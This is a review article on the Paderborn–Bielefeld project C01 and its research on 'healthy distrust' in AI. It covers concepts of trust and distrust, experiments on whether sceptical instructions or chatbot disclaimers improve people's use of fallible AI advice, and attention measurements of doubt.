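# Healthy distrust in AI and its explanations: the research of project C01 in TRR 318

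## The project and its case for distrust alongside trust

Project C01 is a German research project on how people come to doubt artificial intelligence (AI) when they have good reason to. Much research on people's attitudes to AI looks for ways to raise trust. C01's members hold that anyone who works with a fallible system also needs some justified and careful distrust, which they call healthy distrust.

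The project belongs to the Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 318, "Constructing Explainability" (TRR 318), which Paderborn University and Bielefeld University have run since July 2021 with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG). The centre studies explainable AI (XAI), methods meant to help people understand a model's output, such as a heatmap of the image regions behind a classification. Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence* reports more than 60 researchers in 20 sub-projects. The psychologist Ingrid Scharlau and the computer scientist Barbara Hammer have led C01 from the start. Its first phase, on healthy distrust in explanations, ended in December 2025. In November 2025 the DFG agreed to extend the whole centre by three and a half years, with around 14 million euros in funding according to Bielefeld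 University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025). The DFG's *Explanations for healthy distrust in large language models (C01)* lists the computer scientist Benjamin Paaßen as a third head since January 2026. Until June 2029 the group will study academic writing with the help of large language models and try out what Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* calls "perplexing explanations".

### Trust, distrust and reliance

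A dermatologist might photograph a mole and receive the label "benign" from an AI system. The system's trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends partly on how often it labels such moles correctly, not on how the doctor feels about it. Trust is the doctor's attitude. In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, an early paper from C01, Peters and Visser (2023) define trust as a person's willingness to rely on AI where there is risk and uncertainty. Distrust is hesitance to rely, shown in scepticism, wariness and vigilance. Reliance is behaviour, in this case taking the label into account when deciding whether to cut the mole out.

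A doctor may trust a poor system or distrust a good one, and Peters and Visser point to a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality predicted their trust in AI. A doctor may also rely on a system without trusting it, because the clinic requires it. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when the doctor leaves a melanoma in place because of the label, and under-reliance means failing to follow correct advice. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. Appropriate trust, also called "calibrated" or "warranted" trust, matches what the system can do.

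### One scale or two

Whether distrust should have its own name depends on how it relates to trust. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) reviewed research on distrust in organisations and found three models of that relationship.

In the most common model, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, so low trust is the same as high distrust. The sociologist Bernard Barber's definition of distrust differed from his definition of trust only by the word "not". The best-known version is the model of organisational trust that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can "monitor or control that other party" (quoted in Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*).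 Research on trust in automation adopted this model, and research on trust in AI adopted it from there. In 2007 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argued that if trust and distrust are opposites, "there is little added value in treating them as separate constructs".

Another group of researchers keeps the single scale but places suspicion in the middle. A dermatologist who has just seen the system make one startling mistake may become suspicious, neither trusting nor distrusting it. The dermatologist then looks for clues about how to judge its labels, rather than accepting them all or ignoring them. On this view, a person can stop trusting a system without coming to distrust it, and the reverse is also possible.

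Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that trust and distrust are two related dimensions, each running from low to high. Trust concerns what a person hopes for from the other party, and distrust concerns what the person fears. The 2006 review adds that both start low when the person has no information about the other party, and that reasons for each accumulate with experience. The two usually move in opposite directions, but they need not. Someone with both high trust and high distrust pursues the opportunities in a relationship and keeps watching the risks. The dermatologist who uses the system every day and expects to benefit from it, but still examines each mole under magnification before accepting the label, would be in this position.

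If the doctor trusts the system with ordinary moles and distrusts it with moles under a fingernail, a defender of the single scale can easily answer that these are two judgments about two tasks, each with its own place on the same scale. A single label that the doctor both wants and checks is harder for the defender to explain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman place monitoring outside trust, and on their account a doctor who checks has made herself less vulnerable. Lewicki and his co-authors would see the checking as an expression of distrust that exists alongside her trust. Both descriptions fit what she does, so the case makes coexistence conceivable but doesn't show that a second dimension is needed to explain it.

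Questionnaire data offer some support for treating trust and distrust as two dimensions. The scale that researchers most often use for trust in automation has 12 items, five of which measure distrust. Researchers commonly reverse the scores on those five and add all 12 into a single trust score. When Spain and colleagues tested the scale in 2008, as Peters and Visser report, the answers supported two related factors. Tobias Peters, who wrote his doctoral thesis within C01, cites a 2025 analysis with a similar result. This support is weaker than it looks, because items with a negative tone tend to cluster in such analyses whatever they measure. C01 has no better evidence of its own. In his thesis, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Peters concedes that his experiments used only one question each for trust and distrust, that a correlation between two such answers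 is compatible with either model, and that his earlier papers passed over the model with suspicion in the middle. He prefers two dimensions because they are the best fit so far according to overviews of the field, but he acknowledges that the matter is still debated.

### Why add distrust to appropriate trust?

AI researchers have mostly measured trust but not distrust. In *Between map and maze*, a 2026 review of work on trust in healthcare AI, 17 of the 82 papers mention distrust, and some of those treat it as a fixed attitude or as the low end of a trust scale. Peters and Visser think this leaves over-reliance without a remedy.

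Peters and Visser argue that if the doctors in a clinic ignore an AI system too often, raising their trust reduces the problem by making them more willing to rely on it. If they follow it too often, lowering their trust only reduces their reliance overall, so they stop following some correct labels as well as incorrect ones. The doctors need to hold back if, and only if, a label is wrong, which requires the ability to recognise reasons against relying on it. A concept of trust that leaves out monitoring does not cover this ability. "Appropriate trust" comes closer, but Peters and Visser find it ambiguous, because saying that trust is not appropriate may mean either that the doctor should lack trust or that she should actively distrust.

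This ambiguity makes it hard to evaluate a tool by measuring only trust. If a tool marks doubtful labels, doctors' trust might fall because they now see more errors. It might stay level because the tool affects only their vigilance, or rise because doctors who can check a system may feel safer using it. A tool that works could produce any of these results, so a trust score alone cannot show whether it works. The common assumption that explanations raise trust has the same problem, because a good explanation can also reveal a reason for doubt.

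Peters and Visser therefore want to add healthy distrust to the older aim of appropriate trust, since a user who only distrusts will waste good advice. Peters acknowledges in the thesis that "appropriate trust and distrust" would also have been a correct name. He and Visser chose "healthy" to break with the habit of treating distrust as a defect and to remind readers that it can benefit people. In psychology experiments they cite as evidence, distrust or suspicion made people more creative, improved their memory, and weakened their tendency to explain other people's behaviour by character while overlooking the situation. In other experiments, distrustful people did better than trusting people in unusual environments, where routine strategies fail. None of these experiments concerned advice from an AI system.

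The argument has a gap, because distrust as such is no more selective than low trust. A doctor who becomes wary of every label will also reject correct ones. Only distrust that rises when the system errs would do what Peters and Visser ask, and the word "healthy" expresses this requirement. Peters sees part of the difficulty. He notes in the thesis that a person would need a perfect understanding of the task to follow all correct advice and no incorrect advice, and would then need the advice no more than a mathematician needs a calculator. Trust and distrust would also play no role, because nothing would be uncertain. Appropriate reliance in this strict sense is therefore an ideal that people can approach but not reach. For Peters, the right amount of distrust must depend on the risk and uncertainty of the situation, with perhaps practically none for a creative task and a great deal for medical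 advice.

### Doubt about how an institution uses AI

The cases so far concern users who doubt a system because its output may be wrong. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) starts from people in a different position. It observes that official guidelines list what a trustworthy system must offer, from technical robustness and privacy to fairness and accountability, and that their writers seem to expect people to trust a system that meets every requirement. Whether people will trust such a system is a psychological question, but Paaßen and colleagues also ask the normative question of whether they should, and answer that sometimes they should not.

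Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that uses a scoring system to estimate an applicant's future risk of many illnesses, then raises the premium or refuses cover based on the score. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. The applicant will probably still distrust it, and Paaßen and colleagues give several reasons why this distrust may be justified. The company earns more if it overestimates risks, and this incentive is a reason for caution even if the company never acts on it. The applicant also cannot see how the scoring works. A person may also believe that a machine should never make decisions with such high stakes. Better engineering would not remove the company's incentive or settle whether a machine should decide.

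Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to explain why the applicant's position differs from the insurer's. A risk is possible damage that may follow from one's own decision, while a danger is possible damage that comes from outside. Pirates were a risk to a sixteenth-century sailor who knew about them and chose to cross the Atlantic, but a danger to an enslaved man forced aboard the same ship. Knowledge and technology can turn dangers into risks, but only for people who have a say. For example, once umbrellas are widely available, anyone who leaves home without one risks getting wet. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the scoring system, while the applicant, who decided nothing, faces a danger.

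Luhmann tied trust to risk alone, so people who face a danger can at most have confidence (*Zuversicht*) that things will go well. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that on his terms it is meaningless to expect trust in AI from people whose data it processes. As citizens, those people can instead criticise the social systems in which the AI operates. This conclusion is somewhat at odds with the rest of the paper, because Paaßen and colleagues place Luhmann among the theorists for whom trust and distrust are opposites. If the applicant cannot trust, it is not obvious that she can distrust either. Paaßen and colleagues therefore need a concept of distrust that does not depend on having a choice.

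The definition at the end of the paper describes distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly affective, towards a particular practice of using AI in a particular social setting: "the intuition that something is not right about this usage practice". "Healthy" adds that such a stance can be appropriate and desirable. The applicant can have this intuition whether or not anyone asked for her consent.

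Paaßen and colleagues criticise their own idea before defining it. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they argue that a person can doubt anything but not everything at once, so all distrust relies on trust in something else. A doctor can doubt a diagnostic system because she trusts her experience with the disease, while a computer scientist with no medical training may doubt it because of artefacts in the image. Whether distrust is healthy should therefore depend on the trust behind it, and people without relevant experience may have nothing to base their distrust on. Power also matters. If a system works badly for non-white people, white users may never notice how much they trust it, while the people it fails are forced to see reasons for distrust. Even people with well-founded distrust may be unable to act on it, since an employer or a welfare office can oblige them to accept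 results they doubt. Paaßen and colleagues therefore call healthy distrust "a limited option" and say that institutions and regulators must also act.

They also address the complaint that such distrust will delay useful systems while institutions wait for everyone to get over it. They reply that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, together with a steady flow of poorly justified proposals for new uses of AI, warrants taking time to deliberate. This is a fair case for delay in general, but an institution cannot use it to determine which hesitations are justified, and a definition that rests on an intuition leaves this open. The nearest thing to a criterion in the paper is the test of what trust the distrust itself rests on, but the definition does not include it.

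C01's researchers use one term for two attitudes. Peters and Visser mean doubt about a particular output, where a user would take a critical stance "without being outright distrustful towards using the AI at all". Paaßen and colleagues mean doubt about a use of AI and the institution behind it, which may well lead someone to refuse the system altogether. If the insurance applicant's score is perfectly accurate, she has nothing to distrust on Peters and Visser's account, but for Paaßen and colleagues her distrust may be as justified as before. An experiment that counts how often people follow wrong advice can measure doubt about outputs, but not distrust like hers. In the thesis, Peters similarly distinguishes healthy distrust during an interaction with AI from healthy distrust in using AI, and says that the thesis deals with the first.

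### Objections

Some philosophers hold that trusting a machine is a category mistake, and if they are right, distrusting one is presumably a mistake too. They argue that people rely on objects but trust only persons, because only a person can betray them. Someone whose car breaks down has no ground to feel betrayed by it. Paaßen and colleagues grant much of this. They find it unclear what trust in AI means beyond reliance, and they suspect that talk of "trustworthy AI" encourages people to see machines as human. They add that, for most authors, trusting an AI system's medical advice could mean more than relying on a boat to stay afloat. Their best defence is their definition, which makes a practice the object of distrust. The insurer consists of people with interests and obligations, and an applicant can distrust them without making a category mistake. Peters and Visser can answer the objection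 more simply, because they treat trust as willingness to rely under risk, which does not require the trusted party to be a person.

Findings about distrust between people may also not hold for machines, an objection that Paaßen and colleagues raise to the work on which Peters and Visser build. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies described distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct", and included in it a readiness to attribute sinister intentions. A classifier that mislabels a mole has no intentions, and Paaßen and colleagues doubt that the mechanisms by which people detect liars play a major role with AI. Peters replies that trust reduces the complexity of an interaction in both settings, and that it matters in both only under risk and uncertainty. He also cites research on people treating computers as social actors, but warns that not everything carries over. His reply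 is more convincing for trust than for distrust, because psychologists have studied the benefits of distrust largely in connection with deception. The objection applies least to the version of distrust that Paaßen and colleagues themselves defend, because an applicant who suspects an insurer of overcharging faces the kind of conflict of interest that the older research describes.

The psychologist Ruth Mayo raises the most important practical objection. Distrust counteracts the truth bias, which is people's tendency to accept information as true. But in *Trust or distrust?* (2024), a review of research on disinformation, Mayo argues that distrust can also promote belief in disinformation, because people who reject what they hear may adopt a false alternative. As Paaßen and colleagues summarise her, a distrustful mindset also pushes people to disbelieve correct information, which makes it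 a "double-edged sword". Mayo recommends an evaluative mindset, which she also calls Cartesian. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Trust or Distrust?* (2023), an account of the review for a general audience, this means pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it.

Paaßen and colleagues answer that the evaluative mindset helps only people with prior knowledge, whereas many people ask an AI system for advice because they know little. This is true, but it counts equally against healthy distrust, which on their own analysis also requires experience. They also answer that a mindset belongs to an individual, while healthy distrust is a way for people to assert their freedom and take a critical position. This second answer works for doubt about institutions but does little for doubt about outputs, where pausing to judge accuracy is very close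 to what Peters and Visser want from the dermatologist.

Paaßen and colleagues keep the word "distrust" even though they admit that no psychological definition of it met their expectations. They chose it largely for effect, because research on AI treats trust as the only desirable attitude and they wanted a striking phrase to counter that. For doubt about outputs, however, the choice between distrust and evaluation matters in practice. A call for scepticism might help people tell right advice from wrong, or it might only make them accept less of both. In C01's experiments, an instruction to be sceptical did not improve people's decisions.

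## Whether telling people to be sceptical improves their decisions

If distrust helps people reject wrong advice, the easiest way to produce it would be to ask for it. Companies already do something similar when they warn users in a chatbot's window that it can make mistakes. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether asking people to be sceptical improves their decisions. They gave people advice from a supposed AI system and told some of them to remain sceptical. Contrary to their expectation, this group did not make better decisions than a group with neutral instructions.

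### Four experiments with advice that gets worse

Participants worked on one of two image tasks. In the first, they sorted abstract geometric forms into Type A and Type B, using a rule they had to work out from examples. The rule combined a form's colour, its proportions and the direction of one curved edge. In the second, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated fakes. Peters and Scharlau ran each task once in the laboratory and once online, which makes four experiments. The two laboratory versions had 61 participants in total, all students in Paderborn, and the two online versions had 70. The experimenters generated the advice themselves, without an AI system, so they knew when it was wrong. They excluded computer science students from the laboratory versions because those students were less likely to believe the cover story.

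In session 1, all participants judged 216 images on their own. In session 2, one to ten days later, they judged images from the same material, each shown with a label that supposedly came from an AI. For the first 72 images, each label had a 90% chance of being correct. Over the next 72, the chance dropped in three steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and for the last 72 it returned to 90%. To create some risk, the experimenters paid the three best performers a bonus, which was 40 euros in the laboratory.

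The experimenters told both groups that the AI had done very well in a validation test but might still make some errors, and that they should use its labels. They also told the sceptical group that the AI's errors can be very obvious to humans, that intuition can help them spot even the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The contrast was mild because the neutral group had also been told that the AI could make errors.

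### Separating ability from habit

The number of correct answers is a poor measure of how well someone can tell two categories apart. A person who calls nearly every picture a fake will catch nearly all the fakes, even if they can't tell fake pictures from real ones. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell the two apart separately from the tendency to answer "fake".

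Take "fake" as the signal. Calling a fake picture fake is a hit, and calling a photograph fake is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions vary from picture to picture along a bell curve. The curve for fakes lies higher on the scale than the curve for photographs. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the viewer's ability. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off, and c is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

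hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

If the cut-off is exactly in the middle (c = 0), a viewer with d′ = 2.0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%, so she judges about 84% of all pictures correctly. A viewer with d′ = 1.3 judges about 74% correctly, and one with d′ = 0 is guessing. If the first viewer becomes reluctant to call anything fake and moves her cut-off to c = 0.5, her hit rate falls to 69% and her false-alarm rate to 7%. She then judges 81% of pictures correctly if half of them are fake, but her d′ is still 2.0.

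Peters and Scharlau estimated d′ with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. The range matters here because only about a fifth of the advice was wrong, so estimates for wrong advice are based on fewer judgments.

They then subtracted each participant's d′ in session 1 from the d′ in session 2, once for the images with correct advice and once for those with wrong advice. The pair of numbers distinguishes several ways of using an advisor:

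| Use of advice | Change in d′ when advice is correct | Change in d′ when advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring all of it | About zero | About zero |
| Following all of it | Positive | Negative |
| Appropriate reliance | Positive | About zero |

If an instruction reduces over-reliance, people lose less from wrong advice, but if it causes under-reliance, they also gain less from correct advice. Counting how often people agree with the AI shows these effects less clearly, because someone who agrees with a correct label may have known the answer anyway. Session 1 provides a baseline for what people already knew.

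### What the instruction changed

The advice raised average d′ from 0.95 to 1.83, which for a person with a central cut-off means going from about 68% correct to 82%. When the advice was correct, d′ was 2.46, but when it was wrong, d′ was only 0.28, close to guessing.

The sceptical instruction made almost no difference to these gains and losses:

| Change in d′ from session 1 to session 2 | Sceptical instruction | Neutral instruction |
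|---|---|---|
| All advice | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Wrong advice | −0.64 | −0.68 |
| Correct advice | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The 95% interval for the difference between the groups excludes zero only for correct advice. Taken at face value, the sceptical group benefited less from correct advice and was not reliably protected from incorrect advice. Even the smaller benefit is doubtful, because in the raw counts the sceptical group accepted 85.1% of correct labels and the neutral group 85.9%. A Bayesian comparison of those counts favours the conclusion that the instruction made no difference.

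The results of the four experiments also differ. Only the laboratory version of the forms task showed the expected benefit. Results in the online version of the same task tended in the opposite direction, and in the real-or-fake task the two groups' results largely overlapped. Peters and Scharlau find no pattern by task or setting and offer no explanation.

In the abstract they write that the instruction "does not improve but rather worsens" performance. In the discussion they more carefully describe no change, with a small tendency to worsen. The discussion fits the data better, as does Peters's comment for TRR 318's summary of the study, that the instruction "had hardly any impact on the use of advice".

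### Why it may have failed

The instruction may never have produced any distrust. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during session 2, and across those ratings the two groups did not reliably differ on either. Peters and Scharlau conclude that "fostering distrust" was not beneficial, but their data do not show that they fostered it. They found that this particular instruction did not help, which leaves open whether people who are more distrustful make better decisions.

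The correlations are only partial evidence on that question, but they are not encouraging for healthy distrust. People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (r = 0.32) but also gained less from correct advice (r = −0.26), as you would expect if they relied less on all advice. Selective distrust would have reduced the losses without reducing the gains. The correlations can't establish cause, and trust and distrust were each measured with a single, crude question. Peters and Scharlau suspect that some participants answered the question about distrust as the reverse of the one about trust.

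Another possibility is that most participants lacked the knowledge to use scepticism well. The advice contradicted a participant's session 1 answer 11,420 times, and it was right in 66% of those cases. Always following it would therefore have given the right answer 66% of the time, and never following it 34%. Participants switched to the advice 74% of the time when it was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong, so they ended up with the right answer in 71% of cases. (Two of the paper's tables mistakenly swap the columns for switching and not switching; these figures follow the third.) They were already somewhat selective, and a general push towards their own judgment would have lost them more correct answers than it gained. To do better, they needed to know when the advice was wrong.

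Peters and Scharlau did not test whether participants could recognise bad advice, and they name this as a limitation. They cite a 2023 experiment in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones. People who make that mistake cannot tell that the label "real" is wrong, however cautious they try to be. Experts might do better, and might also try harder if an error could harm a patient. The study's bonus for the three best performers is a weaker incentive, so the result may not carry over to medicine or law.

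### Trust falls and stays down

The participants did notice that the advice got worse. At the second rating, after one block of advice at 75% accuracy, their trust and distrust had barely changed. By the third, after the blocks at 60% and 45%, trust had fallen and distrust had risen. It seems to take either many errors or a long run of them to change people's attitude. Neither rating had recovered by the end, although the advice had been 90% correct again for 72 images.

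The published abstract describes the opposite, "an increase in trust and a decrease in distrust" after the advice got worse. This must be a slip, because the results section, the discussion and Peters's comments for TRR 318 all describe falling trust.

Researchers who study trust between people call this pattern the asymmetry principle: trust is hard to gain and easy to lose, and the reverse appears to be true of distrust. The experiment ended too early to show whether participants' trust would have recovered slowly or not at all.

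Their decisions followed a different course. Average d′ was 2.0 before the bad phase, fell to 1.3 in the neutral group and 1.4 in the sceptical group during it, and returned to 2.0 in both groups afterwards. Peters and Scharlau had predicted that performance would end up higher than it began, because participants who had met many errors would be better at rejecting them. Participants did not improve in this way, and they did not start to avoid the advice either. Most likely, they used it in much the same way throughout, and their performance fell and rose with its quality. A participant could therefore report less trust in the AI and still follow its advice, which is a good reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of reliance.

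This result is surprising given research on algorithm aversion. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described how people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its forecasts are better than a human's. The participants should therefore have relied less on the advice in the final phase. Peters and Scharlau suggest that the occasional errors at the start may have weakened the effect of the later ones, and propose repeating the experiment with better advice in the first phase. Algorithm aversion is also not universal. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports, in a survey of this work, that aversion depends strongly on the task, that it weakens when people have even slight control over the algorithm's output, and that in some experiments people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

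### Warnings on chatbots

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers on chatbots and question whether either is useful. They knew of conflicting evidence. Metzger and colleagues (2024) had found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot did not change people's attitudes to its answers. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, got a more favourable result with a disclaimer that kept reappearing. They gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for an assignment, and for some the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. They report that the reminder "may" reduce over-reliance on incorrect advice. However, on the question they analysed, the tutor's help was so often poor that students on average lost marks by consulting it. Using it less would have raised marks on average, so the result cannot show that the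 reminder made students better at telling good advice from bad.

Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning may work if people see it throughout and not only beforehand. A larger experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), gives this idea some support. In it, 400 people answered questions alone and then again with advice from a language model, which the experimenters had arranged to be right about half the time. Some participants saw a reminder under every piece of advice to verify the information. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, this group followed good advice 71% of the time, against 66% without the reminder, and resisted bad advice 56% of the time, against 44%. Peters and Scharlau had hoped for this kind of selective improvement. But each person answered only two such questions, and the reminder brought no comparable improvement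 when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. One result at p = 0.04 among so many comparisons is weak evidence. Two other interventions, highlighting uncertain words and withholding the final answer, mostly made people rely less on the advice, whether it was good or bad.

Experiments from 2026 have not settled whether telling people to be sceptical improves their decisions. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, showed 186 medical students a diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted their own. The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with ChatGPT's standard warning prominently displayed and in 15.3% without it. This is evidence against the idea that a warning only has to be visible at the moment of decision to work. However, the students rarely followed the advice even without the warning, so there was little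 for it to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment could not show whether changing a diagnosis was a mistake.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants classified fictitious tissue samples by colour, with advice that was always wrong for one type of sample (the critical samples) and correct for the rest. In the first experiment, participants who had read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the critical samples while the advice was available, compared with 29% for participants without this information. A third group read the equivalent statement that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and misjudged 20%. A general warning that AI can be biased and make errors had a similar effect in the second experiment, where participants who read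 it misjudged about 17% of the critical samples and the others misjudged 30%.

Vicente and Matute then repeated the second experiment with an added group that received no advice, and the warning's benefit during assistance almost disappeared. Warned participants misjudged 32% of the critical samples and unwarned participants 35%, while people working alone misjudged 4%. After the advice was switched off, the warned group made the AI's characteristic errors in 15% of cases and the unwarned group in 24%. Neither difference between the warned and unwarned groups was statistically significant. Vicente and Matute still recommend such warnings, but their replication is a reason for more caution than they show. The task was also so easy that nobody needed the correct advice, so a warning that put people off all advice would have looked harmless.

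Two smaller studies suggest the same but are weaker evidence, because they relied on what people said about hypothetical or simulated advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about medical chatbot scenarios and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers had little effect on the 52 respondents, who were mostly young and technically literate, but the researchers did not check whether respondents had read the disclaimers.

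A general warning sometimes reduces over-reliance, but not reliably, and there is little evidence that it makes people better at telling good advice from bad. Timing does not explain the differences. Warnings given beforehand have sometimes worked and sometimes failed, as have warnings shown next to the advice, and none of these experiments compared the two directly. A more basic problem is that "this system makes mistakes" applies equally to every answer the system gives, so it gives people a reason to check but doesn't help them decide which answers to reject.

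Making people think for themselves first has the same drawback. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a study of people judging whether two photographs show the same person, some participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it. When they did not ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but also missed more of its correct answers, and overall they did no better than people who saw the advice from the start. People trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

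## Whether visual attention reveals justified doubt

In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) propose that users should notice the errors they are able to recognise and, beyond that, have some sense of when to be suspicious. They do not expect users to spot every error, because a user who could would not need an AI system's advice. The sense of when to be suspicious may be unconscious, in which case a questionnaire would miss it.

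People's decisions may not reveal justified doubt either. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau cite a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people trusted correct advice more than incorrect advice, but also trusted advice more when it was accompanied by a randomly generated heatmap. Such data don't show whether the people who followed wrong advice had noticed anything wrong with it. This matters for helping them, because people who already have doubts don't need help seeing the error.

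The three researchers therefore looked for signs of doubt in visual attention, which operates before a person makes a decision. In their example, a doctor sees the label "cancerous" on a mammogram of dense breast tissue. The doctor knows that mammography works poorly on such tissue, so the label seems wrong and the image may draw more attention than other images.

### Vigilance without blind trust

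The idea of a background sense of doubt has a precedent in research on communication between people. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have cognitive mechanisms that protect them from being misinformed. They compare these mechanisms to how people walk through a crowd. Pedestrians trust each other enough to walk close together, but they also monitor where others are going, mostly unconsciously, and watch more closely when someone behaves oddly.

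Other psychologists had argued that people believe what they hear by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. Sperber and colleagues reply that people could not recognise those circumstances unless they were already somewhat vigilant. If this is right, users should be monitoring an AI's output even when they seem to accept it without question, and a sensitive enough instrument might detect this.

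Vigilance in this sense also differs from thinking carefully about one's own reasoning. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a learner can monitor their own reasoning closely and still accept a confident but wrong claim from an AI, because the problem lay in the AI's message. Vigilance concerns a particular claim from a particular source at a particular moment, so a general test of thinking style would not capture it.

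For Sperber and colleagues, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, while distrust is the opposite of trust. In these terms, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau's experiments were meant to detect something closer to vigilance, although the three researchers call it distrust.

### How flickers measure attention

The Theory of Visual Attention, which Claus Bundesen published in 1990, describes seeing as a race. The items in view compete to enter visual short-term memory, which usually holds three or four of them. They share a limited processing capacity, C, which is the number of items a person can process per second (in hertz, Hz). If there are only two items, researchers call one the probe and the other the reference, and w is the share of capacity that goes to the probe. The processing speeds of the two items are then:

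v_probe = C·w

v_ref = C·(1 − w)

Researchers can infer C and w from the results of the race, which they cannot observe. In a temporal-order judgement, two items on a screen flicker in quick succession, at an interval that varies from trial to trial, and the participant says which flickered first. Krüger, Tünnermann and Scharlau (2016), in *Fast and Conspicuous?*, explain that this method allows the theory to be used with all kinds of images, whereas the usual tests required very familiar symbols such as letters and digits.

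Suppose the probe flickers first and leads by t seconds. It may enter memory during this head start, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−v_probe·t). Otherwise the two items race each other from then on, and the probe wins with probability w. The probability that the participant judges the probe to be first is therefore:

P(probe first) = 1 − e^(−v_probe·t) + e^(−v_probe·t)·w

If the reference leads instead, the probe can win only if the reference has not finished during its head start, so the probe wins with probability e^(−v_ref·t)·w.

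When both items flicker at once, t is zero and both formulas reduce to w. Someone who names the probe in 60% of these trials is giving it 60% of their attention. C determines how quickly the judgements become accurate as the interval grows. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau used a Bayesian model to estimate w and C from the answers at seven intervals.

The researchers expected a wrongly labelled form to attract more attention than a correctly labelled one beside it, which would put w above 0.5. For C, they predicted only that wrong labels would change it. Distrust might make people more alert and raise C, or the mismatch between form and label might take up processing and lower it. C was the less demanding test because a change in either direction would have supported the hypothesis.

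### Harder forms drew less attention

The first experiment, which involved no AI advice, tested whether people pay more attention to forms that are harder to categorise. The 32 participants, all students in Paderborn, learned to sort abstract line drawings of the kind used in the earlier experiment on sceptical instructions. Blue forms were easy because the direction of their curved edge showed their type. Red forms were harder because participants had to judge whether they were wider than high, which is difficult when the two dimensions are nearly equal. After a quarter of the flicker judgements, participants also had two seconds to say which type each form was.

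When a red form appeared with a blue one, the red form received less than half the attention (w = 0.45, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.47). The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the time limit may have led participants to concentrate on the form they could sort quickly.

Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau acknowledge that colour may be a simpler explanation. The blue lines contrasted more strongly with the grey background than the red ones did, and Krüger and colleagues had already used the same method to measure how differences in brightness attract attention. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau think colour is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the lines were thin and the contrasts were of similar size. But only one comparison in the experiment varied difficulty while keeping colour constant. It used pairs of red forms, and difficulty had no clear effect: the harder form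 received 51% of the attention, with an interval that includes an even split.

### Wrong labels barely changed attention

The second experiment, which the researchers preregistered, added the labels. They excluded two of the 51 participants because their flicker judgements were no better than guessing. In each trial, an "A" or a "B" appeared between two forms as the supposed AI's classification of both. The label could be right for both forms, one or neither. The forms then flickered, and participants said which had flickered first and whether the label was correct for each form.

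When one form had a correct label and the other a wrong one, participants divided their attention evenly between them (w = 0.50, interval 0.49 to 0.51). The narrow interval rules out all but a very small average shift towards the wrongly labelled form. Even participants who said they had focused on forms whose labels they were unsure about gave the wrongly labelled form only 51% of their attention.

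The results for capacity are less clear:

| Labels on the two forms | Capacity C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 112 Hz | 106 to 118 Hz |
| One correct, one wrong | 107 Hz | 101 to 112 Hz |
| Both wrong | 106 Hz | 100 to 111 Hz |

The difference between two correct and two wrong labels was 6 Hz, with an interval of −2.1 to 14 Hz. According to the model, the true difference was 1.49 times as likely to be above 5 Hz as below it, a probability of about 60%. The researchers call this "anecdotal evidence", the weakest grade on a common scale. Their abstract overstates this result by presenting the reduction in capacity as something they observed.

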